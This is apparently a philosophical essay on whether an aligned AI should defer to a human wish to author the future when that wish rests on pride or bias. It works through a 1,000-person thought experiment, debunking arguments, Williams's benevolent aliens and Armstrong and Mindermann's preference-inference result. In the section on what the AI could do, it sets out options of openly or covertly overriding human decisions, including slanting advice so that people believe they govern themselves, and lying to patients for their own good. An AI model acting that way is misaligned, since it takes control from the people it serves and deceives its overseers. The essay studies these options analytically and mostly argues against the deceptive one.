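# Whether an aligned AI should respect the human wish to author the future when that wish rests on pride or bias

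## The wish for human authorship and the decision it poses for AI designers

Human authorship means humans making the decisions that shape the future, rather than receiving good outcomes chosen by an AI. Many people want this. In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, stated that humanity must remain in control and that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. Its endorsers include political opponents such as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon. In the institute's own survey, *New Poll* (2026), 77% of likely US voters favored human control.

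The authorship wish is the preference that humanity should author its own future, even if the outcomes are somewhat worse. People with this wish would still want humans to decide after seeing proof that an AI would do better. Others want humans in charge only because they expect an AI to malfunction or govern badly, and such proof would remove their reason.

The wish for human authorship complicates alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act on human values. If people value deciding for themselves, an AI built to serve their values has a reason to leave decisions to them, even those it would make better. Suppose someone shows that the wish comes from pride, overconfidence, or status quo bias, which is a preference for existing arrangements merely because they exist. Whether the AI still has that reason depends on what its designers built it to serve.

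### Deciding, approving and liking the result

People who ask for "human control" can mean very different degrees of control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) helps to distinguish them by sorting today's software agents according to the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

In the strongest arrangement, humans make the decisions. The AI may forecast, draft and advise, but people choose among the options and can add their own. This arrangement includes the operator, whom *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes as in charge of long-term planning while the agent gives support on demand, and the collaborator, who can rewrite the agent's work or take it over at any point.

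A weaker arrangement has the AI decide and humans approve or veto. The agent consults its approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for this level, and the problem becomes more serious as the stakes rise. If an AI that has never been wrong sends a parliament a finished budget each year, the parliament will probably approve it. Even an attentive parliament with a veto can only refuse what it is offered. Reiter similarly argues in *The Authorship Principle* that democracy is collective authorship of the laws, and that electing representatives separates citizens from the power to make them. By that standard, a veto over an AI falls well short of authorship, but so does nearly every existing government. A more forgiving standard would count a veto as partial authorship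 if people understand it and sometimes use it.

In the weakest arrangement, the human is an observer who reads activity logs and has an emergency off switch, and the agent does everything else. People might be delighted with the results, but they would not be authors under the definition above.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and assigns the positions, with the team's consent and for the players' good. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers the team. Similarly, a community could vote to let an AI run things, keep the power to reverse the vote, and remain the author of the arrangement, if not of each decision under it. The case is harder when a community has been asked to delegate in this way and has refused.

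Bales defines disenfranchisement as humans losing their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. On that definition, a single human dictator ruling on whim would be enough to prevent it. Presumably few people who want human authorship would settle for that, because they want a share in it. Sceptics reply that a person with one vote among millions authors nothing. Lovett and Zuehl (2022), in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, answer that people can be joint authors of what their shared intentions produce, even if none of them is the sole author. They also argue that the value of democracy cannot lie wholly in its good effects, because it is easy to imagine an autocracy with better ones. Rule by a capable and benevolent AI would be such an autocracy.

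### Satisfying a wish, improving it and explaining it away

Philosophers and economists call a preference satisfied when the world is the way the person wants it to be, even if the person feels nothing or never finds out. So a wish that humans make the decisions goes unsatisfied if an AI makes them, even if everyone is pleased. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the usual approach to alignment "preferentist". On this approach, an AI aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible, and an AI aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences. They reject this approach and would have AI systems follow standards that suit the systems' social roles and have been negotiated by everyone with a stake. The preferentist approach is still the natural starting point here, because the wish for human authorship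 is a preference and the question is whether it counts.

People can be wrong about what they are choosing, which is one reason to doubt that every preference counts. A diner with a nut allergy who orders pesto without knowing it contains nuts is not well served by getting it. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, describes the influential remedy, which is to look to what a person would prefer if fully informed, and then argues that it is unworkable. Idealized values extend this remedy to what people would want if they were better informed, wiser or more reflective. Correcting the diner's choice takes only one missing fact, but idealizing the wish for human authorship also requires someone to decide what a wiser person is like, including whether that person would be proud.

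A debunking explanation accounts for why people hold an attitude without giving any reason to think the attitude is correct. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman (2019) describes a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet and then learns that its author wrote it as fiction. The reader should stop relying on the book, even though nothing has shown that the events did not happen.

Such an explanation of the authorship wish might be that people want humans to decide out of pride, because coming second to a machine hurts. That hurt is not evidence about who should decide. An overconfident person, by contrast, may sincerely be willing to give up something for authorship but underestimate how much they would lose. Correcting the estimate would not necessarily remove that willingness, but it could reveal a limit to it.

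Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, draw on psychological research which found that people overestimate their own abilities, prospects and control, and that these illusions help sustain motivation and well-being. That research concerns how individuals judge themselves, so it makes a similar illusion about humanity plausible but doesn't establish one. The argument from here on assumes that the wish for human authorship does rest on pride or bias, because the interesting question is what would follow if it did.

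### A community of 1,000 adults

Suppose an AI could run the institutions of a community of 1,000 adults. The institutions would produce 100 units of benefit a year if the AI made the decisions, and 80 if humans made them with the AI's advice. The units cover things such as health, safety, income and free time. They exclude any value in deciding for oneself, because that value is in dispute.

Of the adults, 550 want humans to decide, 350 want the AI to decide, and 100 are indifferent. Investigators, whose work is sound, have traced the wish of the 550 largely to pride and overconfidence.

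This section also assumes that the AI is competent and well meaning, so its estimates of 100 and 80 are right and it does what its designers intended. This is a big assumption, and it sets aside what is probably the best practical argument for keeping humans in charge, which is that nobody can yet be sure of building such a system. But it separates the question of how the AI should be designed from the question of whether anyone can trust it to work as designed.

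Under human rule, the community loses 20 units a year. If the loss falls evenly, each adult loses 0.02 units, and the 450 adults who never asked for human rule together lose 9 of the 20. The wish of the other 550 is therefore partly a wish about how their neighbours will live, unlike the choice of a hiker who turns down a map and gets lost alone.

### Four things the AI could serve

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. For the wish to author the future, a shorter list is enough, based on how the design treats a preference that comes from pride or bias.

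An actual-preference target serves what people want now, whatever led them to want it. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) gives a strong reason to stay close to that target. It starts from the premise that humanity should be able to choose its own future, and warns that a universal target that departs from what people deliberately prefer risks suppressing their ability to pursue the future they want. In the community of 1,000, the actual-preference target seems to recommend that humans decide, because 550 outnumber 350.

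The obvious objection is that some wants come from bad circumstances. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little opportunity may come to want little, so an AI responding to their preferences would entrench the deprivation. A filtered-preference target is meant to address this by removing preferences that fail a test, such as a test of origin, and serving the rest. Here it seems to favor letting the AI decide, but that depends on what "largely" means. If pride wholly explains the wish in some people and not at all in others, the filter has to remove more than 200 of the 550 before the 350 prevail. If pride explains part of the wish in everyone, the designers must choose how much to discount it, and the 350 prevail once each of the 550 counts for less than about 64% of a full vote.

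The choice of test matters as much. Kazeev and Phan would also refuse to serve some majority preferences, but they judge preferences by their content. They want AI to meet minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room beyond those standards for trade-offs that no outside benchmark can settle. Wanting humans to govern, despite known drawbacks, is neither dishonest nor unlawful, so it would seem to pass their test while failing one that judges preferences by their origin.

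Under an endorsed-preference target, an AI serves the preferences people stand by when they consider them in light of the relevant facts. This relies on people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting not to be moved by pride. *The philosophy of wellbeing*, by the Happier Lives Institute, gives the standard example: addiction is bad for someone who wants not to be addicted, however much they crave the drug. For the community, this target seems to imply that the AI should tell the 550 about the 20 units and about the pride, ask them again, and do what they then say.

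An AI with an idealized-value target serves what people would want if they were better informed, wiser or more reflective, so it has to work out what they would say without waiting for their answer. Gabriel notes that this means correcting the preferences people actually show, so the method is no longer strictly empirical. The argument that the AI should decide, because the wiser 550 would have shed their pride and would take the 100 units, assumes that their wish rested only on pride and error.

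A person can want several things at once, which complicates all four targets. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that if preferences operate at multiple layers, it is unclear which layer should have authority. One of the 550 may want humans to rule, wish she were less proud, and also want nobody to correct her pride.

### What the AI could do

Choosing a target leaves open how the AI should act, because it can go along with a wish in several ways and defy it in more than one. The AI in the community has five possible responses.

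- Comply. It leaves the decisions to humans and gives advice. The community gets 80 units.
- Comply and inform. It does the same, and also tells people what human rule costs and where their wish seems to come from.
- Try to persuade. It argues for taking over, then abides by the answer. It needs to win over 101 of the 550.
- Override openly. It takes over and says so. The community gets 100 units, leaving aside any resistance.
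- Override covertly. It lets the assemblies meet and vote, and slants its advice so that they choose what it would have chosen. The community gets close to 100 units and believes it governs itself.

Override is any action an AI takes against the authorship wish for the sake of people's welfare or their idealized values. Restraint, its opposite, is withholding help the AI could give so that outcomes continue to depend on human choices. Plain compliance involves some restraint, since the AI could run the institutions but does not.

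Human raters have judged a rough version of these options. One item in *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a set of test questions inspired by fiction and books about AI, describes a machine that is tasked with optimizing the world by its creators' values but finds those values contradictory. All three raters accepted opening a dialogue with the creators and consulting ethicists, and all three rejected overriding the machine's limits and manipulating people without their consent. This is weak evidence for present purposes because the override was to be carried out "regardless of potential human consequences". A rater could reject that as reckless and still approve of a careful takeover that left everyone better off.

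Persuasion seems innocent by comparison, and it may be if the AI gives people only true and relevant reasons. But a system far better at argument than its audience could probably persuade 101 people whether or not it had the better case. *Constructive Alignment* points out that defining alignment as satisfying expressed preferences does not distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. An AI that had persuaded the majority would meet this definition, because it would be doing exactly what they now prefer.

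An AI graded only on results would drift towards covert override. Kazeev and Phan call this danger a "paternalism loophole". For instance, such an AI would discover that overstating confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to follow it, and would learn to deceive people for their own good. Kazeev and Phan would close the loophole by making honesty a limit on what the AI may do, so that no improvement in outcomes could justify a lie. The actual-preference target also rules out the deception, provided the AI's designers take it literally, because the 550 want humans to decide. Under covert override humans do not decide, even though all 550 would report being satisfied.

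## What exposing the origin of a preference can discredit

In the community of 1,000, investigators have traced the wish of 550 adults largely to pride and overconfidence. Whether this finding deprives the wish of all weight depends on what the origin of a preference can discredit. Philosophers have mostly asked this question about beliefs.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the standard form of a debunking argument:

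- Causal premise: X explains why a person believes that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process, meaning one that does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: the person's belief that p is unjustified.

The simplest example of an off-track process is flipping a coin to decide what to believe. More often the process is a motive such as vanity or self-interest. Kahane gives the example of a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

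The causal premise requires the off-track process to explain the belief so fully that nothing that tracks the truth also helps explain it. An irrelevant cause somewhere in the belief's history is not enough, because every belief has one. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had had more musical talent, but this is no reason to doubt relativity. Kahane discusses a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that can cause self-loathing. Even if they did, the disease may only have prompted Marx to look for good reasons, and those reasons may be what kept him convinced. In that case, discovering the role of the disease would not discredit his views unless the disease also explained why the reasons looked good to him.

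Similarly, one of the 550 might have started out proud and then read a persuasive book about self-government. She would never have opened the book without that pride, but her view now rests on the book.

A successful debunking argument takes away a reason to hold a belief but doesn't show that the belief is false. When Korman's reader learned that the book was fiction, the reader lost a reason to believe that its events happened but gained no reason to deny them.

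Tracing the belief that humans should author the future to pride does not show that human authorship is worthless or that the AI should decide. The 350 adults who would hand the decisions to the AI may also have embarrassing motives, such as laziness or a fondness for new technology.

### From beliefs to preferences

A preference is neither true nor false, so it is hard to say what its cause should have tracked. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, nevertheless groups desires with judgements about what is good, because natural selection has influenced both. She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. If realism is true and selection had nothing to do with these truths, trusting our values is like letting the wind and tides steer a boat bound for Bermuda, which would arrive only by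 luck.

Realists could answer that selection favored ancestors who could see what was truly valuable. Street thinks this is poor science because there is a simpler explanation. Caring for offspring helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they ought to have cared. She concludes that we should reject realism rather than our values. If what is valuable depends on people's own attitudes, there is no independent truth about value that those attitudes could fail to match.

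Kahane points out that people who debunk particular moral views tend to overlook that their arguments have force only against objectivists, his term for realists. Oddly, this means someone might have to give up a belief in the value of human authorship merely because she had changed her mind about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. Opponents of objectivism can still criticize a wish for resting on a factual mistake or for clashing with other things the person cares about, but not for missing an independent truth about value.

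Some people may want humans to author the future because they believe humans decide better. Others may judge that authorship is valuable in itself, and still others may simply want it.

The belief that humans decide better is the easiest to deal with. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, describes Fred, who asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it contains a diamond. Giving him the box would not serve him well. An adult who wants human rule only because she expects it to yield more than 100 units a year is in the same position. Overconfidence explains her mistake, but the true figure of 80 is enough to show that she is wrong. The origin of her belief matters more when nobody has reliable figures. Discovering that she is overconfident then removes her reason to think humans decide better, without showing that they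 decide worse.

Strictly speaking, she does not have the authorship wish, which is a wish for human authorship even at some loss. But a false belief about the size of the loss can affect whether someone who has the wish supports human rule. Suppose Ana would accept human rule if the community lost up to 10 units a year by it, and Ben would accept it at up to 30. Both think the loss is 5. When they learn that it is 20, Ana changes her mind about human rule and Ben does not, although neither of them values authorship any less.

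If objectivism is true and pride fully explains someone's intuition that authorship is valuable in itself, she can no longer rely on that intuition. Kahane observes that we quickly run out of reasons for our judgements about value. For example, it is hard to find any principle that supports the belief that pain is bad in itself, beyond the intuition that it is. If the value of authorship is equally basic, she has nothing else to support the belief that it is valuable in itself.

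Someone who wants humans to author the future may have an independent argument for it, such as Lovett and Zuehl's claim that democracy matters for more than its good effects. But their argument relies on the reader's sense that something would be missing under a benevolent autocrat, and a determined debunker will say that pride produces that sense too.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude neither supports nor undermines it, with one exception. The explanation defeats the argument that an attitude must be justified because everyone has it. Kahane thinks this is too weak, for the reason just given, but Parfit's exception is enough to matter here. If pride explains why 77% of likely US voters favored human control in the Future of Life Institute's poll, the size of the majority is no evidence that human control is valuable.

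A bare preference involves no claim, so it has no justification to lose. Someone may want humans to decide the future just as she might want to be buried in the village where she was born, without supposing that either is better from any point of view but hers. Learning that pride lies behind the wish may make it fade, but it would not show that she had been wrong. If the wish persists, an AI that aims to satisfy people's actual preferences has as much reason to serve it as before.

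A debunker could instead target the designers' belief that an AI ought to satisfy preferences like hers. Perhaps the designers share her pride and find the wish noble for that reason. But this seems unlikely to discredit their belief if they also think the AI should respect preferences they find silly.

### Whether debunking proves too much

Yudkowsky responds to people who ask why anyone should care what humanity would want. He says that whatever they think an AI should care about instead, a human brain produced that thought too, and it has a physical explanation. "This does not devalue XYZ," he writes, where XYZ is whatever the person cares about. Since every preference has a cause, showing that the wish to author the future has one does not by itself discredit it.

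This point is awkward for anyone who wants to discard the wish for authorship but keep the wish for welfare. Evolution explains why people want the health and safety in the AI's extra 20 units at least as well as pride explains why they want to govern. If a bad origin is enough to dismiss the 550, it may also be enough to dismiss the reason for preferring 100 units to 80.

Kahane shows how hard it is to discredit one preference by its evolutionary origin without discrediting others. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene suggests that people neglect distant children only because their ancestors never had dealings with anyone far away, and that learning this makes the neglect uncomfortable to defend. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why people think they should help anybody, so the discovery could just as well lead them to stop caring about nearby children. They can't fall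 back on self-interest either. Concern for oneself is as easy to debunk as concern for others, because animals that looked after themselves left more descendants.

Some utilitarians think that impartial benevolence escapes evolutionary debunking because reason extended it beyond anything evolution would favor. Kahane compares them to someone who meets a man counting the blades of grass in his backyard and tells him to count all the grass in the world. If counting the grass in the yard is pointless, extending the project does not help. In a later paper, *Evolution and impartiality*, Kahane (2014) presents a dilemma for Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who use evolution to argue against giving special weight to oneself and one's own. Their argument, if it works, also undermines the conviction that suffering is bad, so they cannot defend that conviction without giving up their argument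 against partiality.

A natural reply is that only some histories discredit a preference. Kahane agrees that this must be so, since all beliefs have causes and some beliefs are justified. But it is hard to find a test that rules out pride without also ruling out the wish for welfare.

If Street is right, selection did not track truths about welfare either, so a failure to track the truth cannot discredit the wish to author the future without also discrediting concern for welfare. Concern for welfare might be better supported if people had since reflected on it and confirmed that welfare matters. But Street argues that when people reflect on their values, they always judge some by others. If all those values came from the same process, the ones people judge by are as suspect as the ones being judged.

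Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realists against Street's dilemma. If a certain normative claim is true, realists can accept one of the two options she leaves them, and if it is false, they can accept the other. Either way, he argues, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts they already faced about moral knowledge. A defender of authorship could similarly argue that if authorship really is valuable, pride happens to have led people to the right view, but that would reassure only someone who already believed authorship was valuable.

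Another test is whether anything would change the person's mind. The doting mother's admiration for her son is suspect because nothing he did would change it. The 550 may seem to fail the same test, since many of them would want humans to decide however well the AI performed. If they are claiming that humans are more competent, failing the test discredits that claim. But people who value something for its own sake will go on valuing it even when an alternative produces better results. The mother's love for her son doesn't depend on what he does either, and few people would call it a bias. So the test can discredit a belief about who governs well, but it doesn't discredit valuing authorship for its own sake.

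In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet offers a third test, which is whether the process has already produced many false beliefs. Using it requires assuming that we can recognize some clear errors, but not settling what makes moral claims true. Overconfidence does badly on this test, since it is a tendency to overrate oneself. Pride has a more mixed record. It has led people to despise foreigners and persist in failed projects, but it presumably also helped move colonized peoples to demand self-government from administrators who claimed to be governing them well. Most people now think those demands were right, but a designer who discounts whatever comes from pride would have to discount them too.

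All of these tests distinguish between parts of the authorship wish. They most readily discredit beliefs about competence, which people can check against the facts, and least readily discredit what people want for its own sake. Separating the two in actual people requires practical tests for bias. Designers who want to remove preferences because of their origin also need a view about which preferences matter to welfare.

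### Williams's benevolent aliens

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2008) defends an attachment to humanity that looks much like pride to its critics. He ends with a thought experiment in which aliens arrive who are moderately good-looking by our standards, extremely benevolent, entirely reasonable, and much more experienced than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much self-assertion by a species, or too much cultural autonomy, is destructive, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities.

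Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators, including the utilitarians, and resisters, who would organize under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". The community of 1,000 is similarly divided, with 350 people ready to let a better administrator take over and 550 opposed. However, the aliens' plan is more invasive than an ordinary override, because an AI that only took over the institutions would leave the pride of the 550 unchanged.

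The resisters seem to owe the collaborators a reason. Williams begins his answer by claiming that there is no cosmic point of view. Humans matter more to us, which is unsurprising since we are doing the valuing, and we can give them special treatment without believing that they matter more to the universe. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational or self-aware they are.

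Critics compare favoring humans to racism and sexism, which also favor some individuals for being "one of us". Williams thinks they differ in structure. Once racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or moral character of the people they excluded, and these claims served to support the system. People who favor humans do not usually rely on such claims. Williams admits that this does not prove they are free of prejudice, since a prejudice might run so deep that nobody can give reasons for it.

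Williams thinks the resisters are acting on loyalty to their species, or identification with it. We rarely need to spell this out because no other animal can argue with us about it. The aliens could, and the resisters would then be making an ethical appeal, much as a people does when it resists assimilation by a larger one. Williams does not think such appeals are always good, and he mentions the coercive rhetoric, lies and violence that often go with group loyalty.

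Williams also attacks the standpoint that makes the attachment look like a bias. Many utilitarians use the model of an ideal observer, an imaginary figure who knows everything and favors no one. In the simplest version, the observer takes on all the suffering in the world equally, and we are supposed to correct our narrow sympathies by following it. Much suffering comes from animals harming one another, so the observer's view seems to imply that we should police nature, which Williams finds crazy. His deeper objection is that nobody has seriously imagined being this observer. Feeling every creature's suffering as one's own, even for a few seconds, would be "an unendurable nightmare", and anyone guided by it would want to annihilate the planet. He thinks we have to care about some suffering more than other suffering to be sane.

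Williams then supposes that the aliens, still fair-minded and well informed, conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. The collaborators might balk. But they have agreed that attachment to one's own kind is a prejudice, so how could they be sure that their reluctance was anything more? He says the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

The objection that debunking proves too much also applies to dismissing a wish as self-serving. Someone who gives up the wish to govern for that reason will have trouble keeping the wish for humanity to survive, which is at least as self-serving.

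### The replies by Singer and Savulescu

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes Peter Singer's reply to the question, which is that he is on the side that does what is right. Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever find removing humanity to be the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, but he says that if it really were, we should reject the instinct to stand by our tribe. His position is consistent, and Williams has no proof that it is wrong. Williams can only point to how much people would have to give up to follow it.

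The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, whom Grau also quotes at length, argues that the structural difference between racism and humanism is a historical accident. A racist could treat race as a basic reason and offer no justification, just as Williams's humanist does with species. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have worked, not claiming that they had to work that way. Grau reads Williams fairly but concedes most of what Savulescu needs. If a racist who offered no rationalizations would still be wrong, then the lack of rationalizations cannot be what makes loyalty to humanity acceptable.

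Savulescu also thinks that species membership is arbitrary. It depends on being able to interbreed or having certain genes, and neither seems more important than skin color. He imagines finding out that half of the people around us are made of silicon. We would probably not mind much, which suggests that what we care about is whether they are persons, meaning beings with capacities such as self-awareness and rationality.

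Grau, crediting Raimond Gaita and Cora Diamond, answers that the "human being" of moral thought is an everyday concept that developed through our lives together, long before anyone knew about genes. Our silicon neighbours would count as human under that concept, so the example does not show that being human is irrelevant. Diamond's best-known illustration is that we do not eat our dead. A corpse has no interests or rationality, yet it matters to us that it was a human being.

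Savulescu can point to practices on the other side, such as withdrawing feeding tubes from permanently unconscious patients. Together, the practices on both sides suggest that people care about personhood and about humanity, and that neither reduces to the other. They don't show whether people are right to care about them.

Another dispute is whether reasons depend on what people care about. Savulescu holds that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it, whatever we happen to want. He objects that, on Williams's view, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau thinks this is a caricature. For Williams, a person has a reason to do something if sound deliberation could lead her to it from her existing motivations, which include loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as current desires. Indifferent parents could often come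 to care through reasoning or imagination, and if they could, they have a reason to. Grau adds that even if some reasons don't depend on motivation at all, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity.

Defenders of the wish to author the future should hesitate before claiming that there is an independent reason to care about human authorship. Kahane says that Williams need not worry about evolutionary debunking, because Williams rejects objectivism. A defender who claims that there is an independent reason gives up this protection, and then has to explain why pride would have led anyone to recognize that reason.

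Singer and Savulescu make the same complaint about Williams's ideal observer. They say it attends only to suffering, while a sensible observer would also take in happiness and would not want to destroy the planet. Grau thinks such an observer would still face a nightmare. He recalls the question in *The Brothers Karamazov* of whether one would build a happy world on the torture of a single child, and suggests that a decent person who felt all the suffering would find little consolation in the pleasures.

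Singer and Savulescu have the stronger argument here. Perhaps no human could bear the observer's experience, but utilitarians need only the observer's ranking of outcomes, and a person can accept a ranking without feeling everything that went into it. The 100 and 80 units in the community are such a ranking, and people can compare them without suffering a nightmare. Williams's other point, that a ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine what people should do, is more convincing.

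### How far loyalty to humanity goes

Savulescu later co-wrote a more sympathetic paper, *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016), on whether favoring humanity could be like favoring a brother. If you can save either two strangers from drowning or your brother, most people think you may save your brother. But you may not save one person instead of the two because he is of your race, so anyone who defends favoring humanity has to show that belonging to the same species is more like being brothers than like sharing a race.

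They test this with variations on Williams's burning building. In one variation, a permanently unconscious human is in one room and a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person is in the other. They think you must save the alien. In another variation, the human is a person too, and they find it plausible that you may choose the human. A shared history could justify that choice, as when a family keeps a shabby dining table because of what has happened around it. Humans developed their distinctive capacities together, over a history that only they share.

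Partiality of this kind is weak. Pugh and colleagues say it applies only after we have met our more stringent duties to all persons, and they are not certain it is defensible at all. They do not discuss who should govern, but if this partiality extends to that question, it might break a tie between human and AI rule. It would probably not outweigh a loss of 20 units in health, safety and the rest, especially for the 450 adults who did not ask for human rule.

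Jaquet argues that the intuition that humans matter more than other animals comes largely from tribalism, an evolved tendency to favor one's own group, and that this origin discredits the intuition. Very little is enough to trigger this tendency. In one experiment, researchers split participants into two groups explicitly at random and had them allocate money to the others. Participants preferred giving their own group less to letting the other group have more.

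Jaquet is writing about animals, but an unattractive version of the authorship wish would look like this. Some of the 550 may prefer 80 units to 100 because with 80 the machine has not beaten them. If so, they value authorship only as a means to rank.

Williams can dismiss Jaquet's complaint that tribalism evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth, since he does not believe in the kind of truth it would have missed. The complaint that tribalism has produced racism is harder for him to dismiss, because it does not require a view from outside humanity. Humans themselves have condemned many results of their group loyalties. But on Jaquet's broad definition, tribalism also lies behind loyalty to friends, universities and football teams. The bad record of group loyalties in general is a reason to examine the attachment to humanity carefully, but not to ignore it.

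Williams shows that "this is only a human prejudice" does not imply "so it counts for nothing", but I would not say he shows more than that.

 It does not show that the resisters are right, and he grants that people can reasonably argue about the merits of any group loyalty.

Loyalty to humanity also doesn't entail wanting humans to author the future. A collaborator may love humanity and want the AI to run the institutions because humans would be healthier and safer. The resisters have to add that governing themselves is part of the life they are loyal to. That is not a strange thing to add, since people who resist assimilation often think this about their own nation.

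The AI's position also differs from that of the aliens, who have their own standpoint, from which human loyalties look parochial, and who owe those loyalties nothing. An AI built to serve human values has no such standpoint unless its designers give it one, for example by telling it to maximize units of benefit. It has a reason to take the resisters' loyalty into account even if it does not share it. But the 350 who would hand over the decisions are human too, and asking them which side they are on does not settle who should govern.

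## Telling a bias from a value in what people choose

Suppose the community of 1,000 votes every year on who should run its institutions, and humans always keep the job. Clara, one of the 550, has seen the AI's estimates and still votes for human rule. Her votes are consistent with two explanations. She may value deciding enough to accept worse outcomes, in which case an AI built to serve her should leave the decisions alone. Or she may care only about outcomes and overrate human skill, in which case the AI has a reason to take over.

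In machine learning, inferring what people want from what they do is called inverse reinforcement learning. Economists have their own version, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two. Both assume that people act to maximize an expected reward. This can work very well. Researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But the assumption settles Clara's case in advance, because it implies that if she knows the facts and chooses well, she must want something worth more to her than 20 units a year.

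### One behaviour, many possible wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without that assumption. They describe a person with two components, a reward function R and a planner p. R represents what the person wants by giving a score to each action in each situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, ignorance and bias, and it turns R into behaviour. This behaviour, written π = p(R), is what the person does in every situation. An observer sees π and has to work back to p and R.

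Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the person wants. So behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. It also gives an AI no safe way to hedge, because whatever the AI does, under some reward function it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

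Three pairs of planner and reward fit any behaviour and are obviously wrong as descriptions of a human being. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- The person wants only to do exactly what she does, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants only to avoid doing what she does, and is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what she wants least.

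The table gives seven explanations of Clara's votes, including these three.

| How Clara chooses (planner) | What Clara wants (reward) | What would serve that want |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the options accurately | Good outcomes, plus human authorship, worth 25 units to her | Leave the decisions to humans |
| Overrates human rule by 25 units | Good outcomes only | Take over |
| Keeps the existing arrangement unless a change gains more than 25 units | Good outcomes only | Take over |
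| Votes for human rule whatever she wants | Nothing | Anything at all |
| Always does what she wants most | To vote exactly as she does | Leave her alone, since she has all she wants |
| Always does what she wants least | Not to vote as she does | Stop her from voting that way |
| Always chooses what serves her worst | Bad outcomes and no human authorship | Take over and govern badly |

Watching Clara for longer would not help, because the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even if the AI already knows what she would do in every situation. Suppose it knows that she would switch sides if the loss from human rule rose above 25 units. Authorship may be worth 25 units to her, or she may overrate human rule by 25, or she may need a gain of more than 25 before she will accept a change.

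### Why simpler explanations do not win

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simpler explanations would lead an AI toward the absurd ones in the last four rows. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Running a planner on its reward reproduces the behaviour, so no pair of planner and reward can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The degenerate pairs in the last four rows come close to this minimum, because a programmer could build each of them from the behaviour with a few extra lines of code.

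A realistic pair has to contain more, because it must specify how strongly each bias affects the person and when. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number can change what people will pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and nothing simple explains why. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the claim that realistic pairs must contain more, but leave it as a conjecture because a precise definition of "realistic" would come close to solving the whole problem. They do prove that reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, given a reasonable programming language, so simplicity cannot distinguish what Clara wants from its exact opposite.

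Most people would use common sense to reject the degenerate pairs, but that leaves the first three rows, which each describe a recognizable kind of person. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much here either, because valuing authorship complicates the reward about as much as overconfidence complicates the planner.

### Who supplies the missing assumption

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For instance, most of us assume that a man who swears after losing at cards wanted to win.

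Their own example is also a card game. Alice has a poker hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, but her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he holds the unlikely cards, and want to flatter him by losing. The same call could therefore come from wanting to win the hand or wanting to lose it. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she was attending to the cards or to Bob, but only if they already knew what the parts of her reasoning stood for.

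A bet could help show whether Clara's choice comes from bias. If she bets $50 that the AI will outperform the assembly and then votes for the assembly, it is hard to believe that she overrates human skill. But this too rests on a normative assumption, that she wants to win the bet.

An AI's designers make these assumptions when they choose which wants and errors it can consider. They might assume that an adult who knowingly accepts a loss for something wants that thing, or that no sensible person gives up health and safety just to be the one deciding. Either assumption settles Clara's case before the AI sees any votes.

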